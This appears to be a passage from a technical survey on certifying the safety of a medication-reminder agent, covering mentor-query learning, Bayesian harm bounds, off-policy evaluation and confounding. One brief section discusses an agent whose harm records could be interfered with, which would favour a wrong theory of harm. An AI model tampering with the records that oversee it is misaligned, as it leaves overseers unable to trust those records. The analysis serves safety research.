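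The safety certificate combines two calculations. The first gives a worst-case limit on how far wind and the drone's own dynamics can push it off its planned path. The second gives the probability that the person will be close enough for a collision, given that limit. The planner rejects any point on a path where this probability is above 1%.

The certificate assumes that the person does not react to the drone and that one of the values of β describes what they will do next. It also uses the collision probability at the path's most dangerous moment instead of the probability for the whole path. If the chance of a collision were 0.9% at each of ten moments and these chances were independent, the total would be 8.6%, but the planner would use 0.9%. Fisac and colleagues point out that independence is unrealistic, because a person's position changes smoothly, and acknowledge that their figure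 tends to underestimate the risk. They argue that the drone can correct an underestimate by replanning before it gets close. A reminder agent cannot do this, because it cannot take back a message that the patient has read.

The tests used recordings of 16 people walking and a simulated drone. When people walked around an undetected spill, the drone that updated β generally stayed further from them than drones with a fixed β of 0.05 or 10, and it also reached its goal sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, the drone that updated β kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster. The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated drone, so the tests did not check the assumption that people don't react to it.

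A motion-capture system measured the walkers' positions about 235 times a second, and an unexpected step was harmless in itself. But a patient provides perhaps one or two observations a day, and the most informative unexpected action, taking a double dose, can harm the patient.

### What a safe record shows

The reminder agent can learn from prompts that go well, but only slowly. A prompt is safe with probability 0.999 if the user is careful and 0.969 if the user is careless. The odds that the user is careless start at 1 to 9, and each safe prompt multiplies them by 0.969 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.97.

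| Prompts without a double dose | Probability that the user is careless | Chance that a careless user would have had a double dose by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 12 | 7.2% | 31% |
| 50 | 2.4% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 96% |

The probability that a user is careless falls to 0.5% after 100 safe prompts because most careless users have been harmed by then. If 100 of 1,000 users are careless, then after 100 prompts each, about 814 of the careful users and four of the careless ones have had no double dose, and four in 818 is 0.5%. The other 96 careless users have already been harmed, which is why rare harm is so hard to learn about by experience. A double dose on the first prompt would raise the probability that the user is careless from 10% to 78%, but the agent would already have failed to prevent the harm.

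The record may also be incomplete. If the pill bottle detects only half of all double doses, 100 prompts without a recorded double dose lower the probability to 2.4%. An agent that assumes the record is complete would still calculate 0.5%.

Asking for help is much more efficient than learning from prompts alone. Suppose a nurse who knows the patient can correctly tell whether the patient is careful or careless 90% of the time, whichever type the patient is. If she says the patient is careful, the probability that the patient is careless falls from 10% to 1.2%. The agent would need about 72 safe prompts to learn as much, and asking the nurse doesn't risk a double dose.

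### How long an agent must keep asking

It would be expensive to ask about every decision for ever. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study whether an agent can ask less and less often and still be safe. In each round, the agent receives a description of the situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent never learns these probabilities. Multiplying them over all T rounds gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is

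Pr(the mentor avoids catastrophe in every round) − Pr(the agent avoids catastrophe in every round)

with both facing the same situations. The agent may apply the mentor's answers to similar situations. If it uses the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation.

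The paper's first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, any agent that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero will face cases where it is almost certain to cause catastrophe and the mentor is certain to avoid it.

The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent can't infer the right action in one section from the right actions in others. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and situations range from 0 to 1. A wrong action then has an average risk of 1 in 40,000 of causing catastrophe. An agent that has asked about 1,000 sections has to guess in the other 9,000, so it acts wrongly in roughly 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−450,000 ÷ 40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

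This example depends on a mentor whose choices follow no pattern. The second theorem gives a positive result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, consider policies of the form "prompt if the bottle has stayed closed for more than h hours", with h unknown. A policy that prompts after a shorter gap must also prompt after a longer one, so the VC dimension is 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. A finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement, is enough without that condition.

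The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight (if there are infinitely many, it uses a finite set that approximates them). In each round it then does the following:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, pick a policy at random according to the weights.
3. Take the action that this policy recommends if the mentor has shown the same action in a nearby situation. If not, ask.

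The random questions limit the number of wrong actions, and the last step limits how dangerous each one can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

The guaranteed progress can be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds when n is 1, and more than four trillion times as many when n is 10. An actual agent may ask fewer questions than this upper bound allows, but a reminder service could not rely on the theorem to predict when a patient's nurse will stop getting questions.

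The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor. A nurse who sends a careful user 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of causing at least one double dose, so an agent with no regret may do equally badly. Plaut and colleagues say that it may be better not to build a high-stakes application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. In their model, the mentor's action depends only on the description the agent also receives. The theorem therefore does not cover a nurse who treats two patients differently because of something the agent cannot observe, although such knowledge is a large part of what makes her useful.

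### When a mistake changes everything that follows

The first model covers only safety and compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations. But an agent's actions also determine which situations it will face. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn rewards in an environment where some changes are permanent and nobody resets it.

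The 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help, the agent cannot know which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some earlier theorems avoid this problem by measuring only how well the agent acts from whatever state it has reached. An agent that has chosen the bad action then counts as a success, because its later actions cannot change its rewards. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

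Under assumptions like those of the earlier paper, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero. The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns high rewards here. There may be infinitely many states, which matters because an agent that deals with people will rarely meet exactly the same situation twice.

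A vanishing average is a weaker guarantee than a vanishing total. It rules out a fixed chance of losing all rewards halfway through, since that would remove a fixed share of the total. But it allows any number of recoverable mistakes, provided they become rarer. For example, if a double dose reduces the reward once and treatment then continues, the theorem does not limit the total number of double doses.

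### Judging each action by the worst plausible theory

An agent may have no mentor, or it may need a way to decide whether an action is dangerous enough to justify a question. For these cases, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking every action against all the theories that are still plausible. A theory is a complete set of probabilities for what the agent will observe and whether harm will occur. The check works if the true theory is among the plausible ones, and the proof shows that it probably is.

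Let p* be the initial probability of the true theory, and w its probability after some observations. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule gives

new w = w × Pr(z; true theory) ÷ Pr(z; average over theories)

Observing z therefore multiplies the inverse, 1 ÷ w, by Pr(z; average over theories) ÷ Pr(z; true theory). The expected value of this factor is the sum, over all possible observations, of the factor times Pr(z; true theory). The true probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of average probabilities that is at most 1. So 1 ÷ w never rises in expectation.

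The probability that a positive quantity with this property ever reaches 1 ÷ δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price were more likely than that to multiply by 1 ÷ δ, an investor could make an expected profit by waiting for that increase. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true theory never falls below δp*.

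The agent now ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined probability is at most 1, so if α is smaller than δp*, the true theory stays in the set. This gives the harm bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

Pr(harm; true theory) ≤ the largest Pr(harm; theory) among the theories kept

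The agent does not need to know which theory is true. The observations need not be independent either, so the bound holds even though the agent's choices affect what it observes. But the true theory must have had some initial probability, so the bound does not apply if a patient is of a type that nobody included. If that probability is low, the agent must keep more theories and therefore be more cautious.

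If δ = 5% for the reminder agent, α must be below 0.005, because the careless type starts with a probability of 10%. With α = 0.0049, the agent has to treat the risk of each prompt as 0.031 until it has seen 103 prompts without a double dose. A careless user has a 3.9% chance of reaching that point, which is within the theorem's 5% limit.

A guardrail that blocks any prompt with a risk bound above 1% would block the first one. It would then block every later prompt too, since only prompts provide evidence about the user in this example. A 4% limit would allow every prompt, but the careless user's risk would still add up over the course because the bound applies to one action at a time. An outside source of evidence, such as the nurse, would let the agent learn about the user without sending prompts. Bengio and colleagues likewise suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could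 help limit overcaution.

One experiment applied the guardrail to a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten options and "died" if a reward exceeded a threshold. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. For actions with a true 50% chance of harm, high values of α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the risk. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the risk over all theories, so the proof brought no clear practical advantage in this test.

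Unrecorded harm causes a further problem. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. As long as the records are correct, both theories fit any amount of data equally well. If the records fail, the evidence starts to favour the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating interference with the records as a harm in itself, so that the agent tries to avoid the first failure.

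### Making the question unnecessary

An agent does not always have to find out which theory is true. Guo and Wang (2026), in *Distinguish or Homogenize*, describe a rescue robot in a mine with 14% of its battery left. Its sensors suggest either a methane leak or smoke from a fire. Identifying the gas would use 6% of the battery. Opening the ventilation doors would also use 6%, and would make it safe to leave through the main shaft in either case. The robot does not have enough power to do both and still get out.

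The main theorem gives a lower bound on the evidence an agent needs to tell two models apart. If the agent may be wrong with probability at most δ, and with probability g it reaches a situation where one plan suits both models, the bound is kl(1 − δ − g, δ). Here kl(p, q) = p ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)), which measures how strongly observations with probability p count against a model that gives them probability q. The bound falls as g rises and reaches zero at g = 1 − 2δ.

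With δ = 5% and no plan that suits both types of user, the evidence requirement is 2.65. One prompt to a careful user provides 0.027 on average, so the agent would need about 98 prompts to identify such a user from responses alone. If the agent could make one plan safe for both types with probability 90%, the theorem would require no evidence. The locking dispenser described earlier would serve the same purpose as the ventilation doors.

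In simulated tests on computer networks and grid worlds, with no human participants, the planner performed better when it could take actions that made a shared plan possible. The benefit disappeared when these actions were replaced with others that carried the same penalty but did not make a shared plan possible.

### The helper is an uncertain user too

All methods that rely on questions replace some uncertainty about the user with uncertainty about the helper, who is sometimes the user. The wheelchair's passenger can reliably say where they want to go, but a patient who forgets whether they have taken a pill is a poor source on that point. The patients most at risk of a double dose are likely to give the least reliable answers, and asking again doesn't help if the same memory lapse produces both answers.

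A professional may lack information that the agent has. For example, the bottle may have registered an opening this morning, while the nurse knows only that the patient often forgets. She may sensibly recommend a prompt when the agent has evidence against sending one. The partially observable off-switch game models this kind of problem. In the game, an agent can act or defer to a person who may switch it off, and the two have different information. Always deferring can then lead to worse decisions, even if the person reasons well.

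The agent could send the evidence along with its question. Doshi-Velez and colleagues assume that the expert has the full history of actions and observations and also knows the true model. A nurse can read a short history, but nobody can give her the true model of a patient, and reading the history makes each question take more of her time.

The helper may also fail to answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call it a strong assumption that someone will always respond, and in both papers by Plaut and colleagues the answer arrives before the agent has to act. If the agent can safely stay silent, the patient only misses some reminders when the nurse is absent. But if missing the medicine is dangerous, the guarantee has to include the probability that nobody replies in time.

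Asking the user can still help when some answers are mistaken. Doshi-Velez and colleagues have the agent assume that each answer has a 30% chance of conflicting with the correct model, so one bad answer does not rule that model out. Kosoy's work, discussed in the 2025 paper, shows that an agent can even outperform its mentor in the long run. This result requires that the mentor take only safe actions and sometimes take the best one, and that the number of possible states and theories be limited.

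In the medication example, suppose the agent asks a fallible nurse about each patient once, at the start, and sends no prompts to patients she considers careless. The risk for each type of user, averaged over her right and wrong answers, must stay within the 5% limit. If she misses a careless patient with probability e, the risk for careless patients over n prompts is e × (1 − 0.969ⁿ).

| Chance that the nurse misses a careless patient | Prompts allowed for patients she considers careful |
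|---|---|
| 50% | 3 |
| 20% | 9 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 51 |

In the last row, the careful users' own risk sets the limit. Even a nurse who misses half of the careless patients raises the number of prompts from one to three. But the careless patients she misses have a 50% chance of a double dose over 22 prompts, and any careful patients she wrongly considers careless get no reminders.

A second opinion could reduce the first of these errors. If two nurses each miss 10% of careless patients and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same patient only 1% of the time. But if both rely on the same chart, they may make the same mistakes, in which case the second answer adds nothing. The guarantee therefore needs figures for how often each helper is wrong and how often they are wrong together. These would most plausibly come from comparing nurses' past judgements with what their patients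 went on to do.

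## Certifying a policy from records of real users

A designer can use records of how past patients responded to estimate a nurse's error rate. With enough records, the designer can also test the agent's whole policy against what people actually did, without writing down a user model, and release the policy only if the test shows that violations are rare enough.

Most of the guarantees so far depend on a description of people or helpers, and they fail if the description is wrong. Records can reveal what a description leaves out. If some patients take pills from an old bottle in the kitchen, the resulting double doses can appear in the records even if no designer thought of the bottle. The test also does not depend on how the policy works inside, so it applies to a neural network as easily as to a simple counter. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva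 and colleagues, 2019) points out that, with its method, the people who set the requirement need only recognise a violation, not know which policies cause it.

Applying Lu and Yi's test on fresh runs, described earlier, would mean giving the new policy to a sample of people and counting the violations, which would expose those people to a policy that nobody has checked. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates a new policy's results from records made under an old one.

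### Reweighting old records

Suppose an old reminder service tossed a fair coin each day to decide whether to send a prompt, and a new policy would send one every day of a five-day course. About one old record in 32 contains five prompts. Chance alone determined which records these were, so they are a fair sample of what would have happened under the new policy. The designer can discard the other records and count the double doses in these.

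Importance weights extend this idea to policies that match the old records only partly. If Y is any result of a run, π₀ the old policy and π the new one, then

E(Y; π) = E(Y × w; π₀), where w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) ÷ π₀(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ is everything the agent had observed before choosing it. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) call this the importance sampling formula in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. It follows from writing out the probability of a run, which is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the probabilities of everything the user and the sensors do. The user and sensor probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The weights therefore contain no user model, and the user's state can stay hidden. In the coin example, a record with five prompts has a weight of 2⁵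 = 32, and every other record has a weight of 0.

Because the weights multiply, the number of old records needed doubles with each extra day in a course. As with the 59 prompts mentioned earlier, 59 courses without a double dose show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of courses contain one. To find 59 matching courses, the designer needs about 1,900 old records if courses last five days, about 60,000 if they last ten, and 63 billion if they last 30, which is several times the number of people alive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same problem for any deterministic policy tested on uniformly random data, and concludes that weighting whole runs works only for new policies very close to the old one.

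Even a small difference between the policies compounds over time. If the new policy prompts with probability 0.6 each day instead of 0.5, the average squared weight, which largely determines the variance, grows by a factor of 0.6² ÷ 0.5 + 0.4² ÷ 0.5 = 1.04 per day. It reaches a manageable 3.2 after 30 days, but about 1.6 million after a year.

Other methods weight each state, instead of each run, by how much more often the new policy would visit it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites theory in which the best achievable error then grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the length of the run. But these methods need the recorded state to capture everything relevant to what happens next, and a user's state is mostly hidden.

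Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves that hidden state can make it exponentially hard for any method to evaluate a new policy from an old policy's records. In the proof, an agent's first step leads to one of two lanes, but nobody knows which. The lanes look identical, and only a noisy reward at the end depends on the lane. The old policy sometimes passes through a gate that puts the agent in a known lane, which erases the effect of the first step. The new policy never uses a gate, so only old runs without one provide evidence about the new policy. Long runs without a gate are rare, even though the old policy tries every action with probability at least 1/6 at each step.

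| Length of the run | Old records needed for 90% reliability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 43 |
| 12 | 1,110 |
| 24 | 143,982 |

Seven runs are enough, whatever their length, if they are made under the new policy itself. Jajoo designed the example as a worst case, but something similar could happen if a nurse phoned patients every few days and each call restored good habits, because the records would then contain very little evidence about a month of prompts with no calls.

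### Propose a policy, test it, or refuse

A weighted average is only an estimate, and a few records with huge weights can dominate it, so the designer needs a confidence bound to certify a policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a method that caps each weighted score at a number chosen without looking at the test data. Capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound computed from the capped scores still holds for the true value.

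It therefore matters which outcome scores 1. If safe runs score 1 and violations score 0, capping lowers the estimated probability of safety, which errs on the side of caution. If violations score 1 instead, capping lowers the estimated probability of a violation and makes the policy look safer than it is.

Choosing the policy from the same records creates another problem. Suppose a designer tries 27 policies, all slightly too dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 75%. The algorithms of Thomas and colleagues, which they call Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, prevent this. The usual version has four steps:

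1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a policy that promises high reward and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to compute a confidence bound on the harm that this one policy would cause.
4. Return the policy if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The requirement is Pr(g(π̂) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − β, where π̂ is the policy that the algorithm returns and g measures how far its expected harm exceeds the limit. The probability is taken only over the random sampling of the data. For the reminder agent, g(π̂) could be the probability of a double dose during a course, minus 0.05. If the algorithm finds no solution, the old policy stays in place. The designer cannot then adjust the rejected policy and test it again on the same records, because repeated tests would make an unsafe policy more likely to pass by chance, which the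 split was meant to prevent.

Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. The policy was a rule for the insulin dose before a meal:

dose = (blood glucose − target) ÷ CF + carbohydrate in the meal ÷ CR

A doctor set a range for each of two personal numbers, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the patient used a random pair from these ranges each day. The algorithm could switch to one of 27 smaller regions, each covering a quarter of the original, if it had 95% confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. Because there were so few candidates, it tested them all on the same records instead of splitting the data. It used a stricter confidence level for each test, dividing the allowed 5% chance of error by 28 to cover the 27 candidates and the old policy.

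In 200 trials, the algorithm never chose a region that made low blood sugar more common. It found an improvement in some trials after one month of data and in every trial after five months. A comparison algorithm that chose the region with the highest estimated reward often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar.

These results are encouraging, but the task was easier than certifying a reminder agent. Each day was a separate run with a single pair of numbers, so the weight was one ratio rather than a product of ratios over many days. The simulator also recorded blood sugar every minute, so each day provided a lot of evidence about harm. The algorithm protected the patient only from the harm the designers had specified, and the new settings often increased the time spent with high blood sugar.

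The confidence bounds came from Student's t-test, which treats the average of the records as normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on such an approximation. The approximation greatly reduces the amount of data needed. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), gives the example of predicting job applicants' aptitude without favouring one group. A version with a strict bound needed about 500,000 data points before it usually found a solution, while the t-test version needed about 1,500.

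However, the t-test can fail when harm is rare. Its upper bound is the observed average plus a multiple of the observed spread. If 20 prompts to a careless user cause no double dose, which has a 53% chance of happening, the average and spread are both zero, so the upper bound on the user's risk is zero too.

Recent work applies the same test-before-release rule to other systems. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies language models that generate N responses and return the one with the highest score. Its method raises N above 1 only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement is positive, but the proof that this rule does no harm holds only in the limit of infinite data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) builds on an algorithm that departs from the old policy only in situations with enough recorded data.

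Like the insulin test, both methods compare the new policy with the old one. If the old reminder service caused many double doses, a new one could pass such a test and still exceed the 5% limit. Thomas and colleagues note that a designer can instead use a fixed limit, which the reminder agent needs.

### How many records rare harm requires

Suppose the new policy has sent n prompts, the prompts are independent, and no double dose has followed. If the risk per prompt were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out every risk above p with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

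n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.004, n is 748, which would support a plan of 12 prompts under the 5% limit. If the true risk were 0.004, collecting 748 prompts would cause three double doses on average, so people have to bear a real risk before the policy can be certified.

If the agent prompts a user daily for a year, the risk per prompt must be much lower. Keeping the chance of any double dose that year to at most 5% requires (1 − p)³⁶⁵ ≥ 0.95, so p can be at most about 0.00014. By the formula, certifying this takes about 21,300 prompts without a double dose, or 58 years of daily prompts.

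The designer could also count each person's whole course of prompts as one trial, and test 59 people for a year each. This takes almost the same number of prompts, but prompts to the same person no longer have to be independent. The test then includes the effects of a person's hidden type, a habit that builds up, or growing irritation with messages.

Requiring zero incidents would reject many good policies. The table therefore allows for a few incidents and gives the chance that a policy passes if its true risk is 1% per year, well within the limit.

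| Double-dose courses allowed | Year-long courses needed | Chance that a policy with a 1% risk passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

The designer has to choose a row before seeing the results, because extending the study after each incident would give a dangerous policy several chances to pass.

These numbers assume that the records come from the new policy. Old records with importance weights usually contain less information, so the designer needs more of them. *PERRY* (2025) computes confidence intervals for a new policy using auxiliary data, but it checks the coverage of its 95% intervals over 50 repetitions, which is too few to distinguish a 5% error rate from an 8% one.

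### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee with fewer records. It uses past cases to set a range that should contain the next person's result with a stated probability. It requires only that the past cases and the next one be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

If exactly one of 20 exchangeable courses contains a double dose, it is equally likely to be any of the 20. The chance that the first 19 are clean and the last is not is therefore at most 1 in 20. A designer who releases the policy only if the first 19 courses are clean has at most a 5% chance of both releasing it and harming the next person with a double dose.

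This guarantee is weaker than the one from 59 clean courses because it averages over all the records the designer might have collected. A policy with a 10% risk has a 14% chance of producing 19 clean courses, but only a 0.2% chance of producing 59. If it does produce 19, every later user faces the 10% risk.

Past cases from an old policy are not exchangeable with the next case under a new policy, so the weights are needed again. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) builds intervals for the total reward of a new policy over an unlimited number of steps. Its theorem guarantees the intended coverage minus a term for errors in the estimated weights and returns, and only as the number of records goes to infinity. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) covers choosing an action from prediction sets. Its proof uses calibration cases in which the old policy took the recommended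 action, which resembles picking out the old courses with five prompts in the coin example. The proof also assumes that the old policy's action probabilities are known.

### Whose records, and of which actions

Treating prompts as independent when they are not can make a test far too lenient. Suppose all 748 prompts go to a single patient. One patient in ten is careless, so the average risk of a double dose at the first prompt is 0.004, and a policy with this risk should pass only 5% of the time. But the patient has a 90% chance of being careful, and a careful patient has a 47% chance of no double dose in 748 prompts, so the policy passes about 43% of the time. The records give an accurate estimate of that patient's risk but almost no information about other patients.

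A record from one person supports a certificate for that person, which is what Thomas and colleagues aimed for with their simulated patient. But for a harm as rare as a double dose, the 748 prompts needed would take more than two years to collect at one prompt a day.

For a certificate to cover a population, the people in the records must resemble those who will use the agent. Careless patients may be less likely to join a study, or more likely to leave it. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) warn that unrepresentative data give too little weight to some people, and that even representative data can average the harms to some with the benefits to others. They suggest evaluating protected subgroups separately. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of the population, a random sample needs about 590 people to include 59 from that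 subgroup, and evaluators can form subgroups only from traits that the records contain. The certificate also stops being valid if users change after release.

The old policy must also have tried the actions the new policy would take. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this requirement applies only to the situations the new policy would lead to, so the records need not cover everything. Still, Thomas and colleagues could not have evaluated any new insulin setting if the patient had used the same pair of numbers every day.

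The result again depends on whether violations or safe runs score 1. Suppose the new policy sends a late-evening prompt in 20% of runs and the old policy never did, so no old record matches those runs. If violations score 1, the unmatched runs add nothing to the estimated harm, as if they were all safe. If safe runs score 1, the estimated probability of safety cannot exceed 80% on average, and the policy will almost certainly fail certification.

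### When a hidden cause steered the old decisions

The weights are also valid only if the old policy's choices depended only on what the records contain. This holds if a coin flip decided whether to prompt, but not if a nurse used unrecorded knowledge of her patients. Suppose she can tell which patients are careless, and on each occasion prompts careless patients with probability 0.1 and careful ones with probability 0.9. The patient's type then affects both her decision and the outcome but is not recorded, a problem statisticians call unobserved confounding.

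Most of the recorded prompts then went to careful patients, so the risk per recorded prompt is only 0.0014, while a new policy that prompted everyone would have a risk of 0.004. Collecting more records would make the estimate of 0.0014 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.004. The records understate the risk of an agent that lacks the nurse's judgement, and they understate it more when her judgement is better.

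Namkoong and colleagues note that the assumption of no hidden cause almost always fails when the old decisions came from an unknown policy. Doctors, for example, use what they see and hear from a patient, and much of it never reaches the medical record. Confounding-robust evaluation replaces the assumption with a limit on how strongly hidden causes influenced the old decisions. Kallus and Zhou express the limit as a number Γ:

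1 ÷ Γ ≤ (odds of the old action, given the hidden cause) ÷ (odds of the action in the records) ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means that hidden causes had no influence. When Γ is larger, the true probability of each old action is uncertain, and so is its weight. The method therefore returns the lowest and highest results that fit the data.

The nurse prompts on 82% of occasions overall, so the recorded odds of a prompt are 0.82 to 0.18. For careless patients the odds are 0.1 to 0.9, 41 times lower. With Γ = 41, the recorded risk of 0.0014 becomes a range from 0.0011 to 0.011. The range contains the true risk of 0.004, but it is too wide to support more than four prompts, although the true risk would allow 12.

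The range can become useless over many decisions. Suppose a nurse previously prompted on half of the days, and the new policy prompts daily for 30 days. Suppose also that standard weights applied to unlimited records give an estimated 1% probability of a double dose per course. The table shows the range of true probabilities consistent with this estimate.

| Γ | Hidden causes affected one decision | Hidden causes affected all 30 |
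|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 0.95% to 1.05% | 0.25% to 4.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.83% to 1.25% | 0.004% to 95% |

Namkoong and colleagues show that even slight confounding at every decision can bias an estimate by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so they concentrate on cases where confounding affects only one decision. In their example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, they assume that unrecorded illnesses influence the first decision about antibiotics and that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In simulations of sepsis and autism treatment, their bounds were narrow enough to be informative. Their approach does not suit a nurse who decides each day whether to remind a patient, because unrecorded factors could influence every decision.

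Kallus and Zhou use a different restriction, which permits hidden causes at every step as long as earlier actions do not influence them. A hidden cause can be a fixed trait of the patient or a chance event on the day, but not annoyance that builds up with repeated reminders. Without such a restriction, they write, the bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative". *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) derives worst-case bounds for runs of limited length when the hidden causes are drawn anew in each period.

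Computing the bounds is also hard. Kallus and Zhou demonstrate their method on a two-state random walk and a grid of nine squares, and suggest an approximate search for larger problems. If the search misses the true worst case, the range it returns is too narrow, and a safety certificate based on it could be wrong. Kallus and Zhou prove that the exact bounds become correct as the data grow, but they give no confidence level for a particular number of records.

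The records can't reveal Γ either, because they don't include the hidden cause. A designer can instead ask how large Γ would have to be before the policy failed. In the 30-day example, with a 5% limit, the policy passes up to Γ = 9 if hidden causes affected one decision, but only up to about 1.11 if they affected all 30. The policy would lose its certificate if a nurse's private impressions lowered her chance of prompting from 50% to 47% each day.

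A program that chooses the prompts by a known random rule removes this doubt, because Γ is then 1 by design. Partly for this reason, Kallus and Zhou recommend using evaluations of old records to decide whether a randomised trial is worth running, not to replace one. They add that such evaluations are crucial before a trial, because a bad policy can harm participants.

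## Do the modelled users resemble real ones?

When there are too few records, or unrecorded factors influenced past decisions, a designer cannot certify a policy from data alone and must rely on a user model or a set of them. The guarantee then holds only if the model is right about real users.

A simple bound shows how close the model has to be. Suppose that after every possible history, the real user's response probabilities differ from the model's by at most ε, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. One can then pair the two users so that they give the same response at each step except with probability ε. Over T responses, this gives

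|Pr(violation; π, real user) − Pr(violation; π, M)| ≤ T × ε

The reminder plan with 12 prompts has a risk of 4.7% under a limit of 5%, so the bound allows an error of only about 0.00025 per prompt. Estimating a risk of 0.004 that precisely, with 95% confidence, would take about 245,000 recorded prompts, even if all users were alike.

Few designers will have such a model, so it matters how wrong user models usually are, and in which direction. Researchers have compared user models with people's actual behaviour in two fields, aircraft collision avoidance, which has decades of radar data, and customer service by language models, where the first large comparisons date from 2026.

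### Advice that a pilot may not follow

Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft. When it predicts a possible collision, it issues an advisory telling the pilot, for example, to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot has to carry out the advisory because the system does not steer the aircraft. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, partly because an advisory was not followed.

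The current version, TCAS II, uses fixed rules. ACAS X, its intended successor, looks up its advisories in tables. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023) explains how engineers produced these tables for ACAS Xa, the version for large commercial aircraft. They modelled the problem as a POMDP with probabilities for the pilot's response, and solved it by dynamic programming. ACAS X therefore uses tables computed from a model in advance, rather than learning by trial and error.

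*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) describes a simpler system of this kind. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a penalty of 0.01 to a first advisory. A first advisory is therefore worth issuing if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. Strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a similar penalty.

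The calculation starts at the moment of horizontal conflict, when the cost of each state is known, and works backwards. With k seconds left, the expected cost of advisory a in state s is

Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

where C is the immediate cost, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the next advisories a′. The program fills in a table of these costs for up to 39 seconds. In flight, the system estimates how much time is left and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

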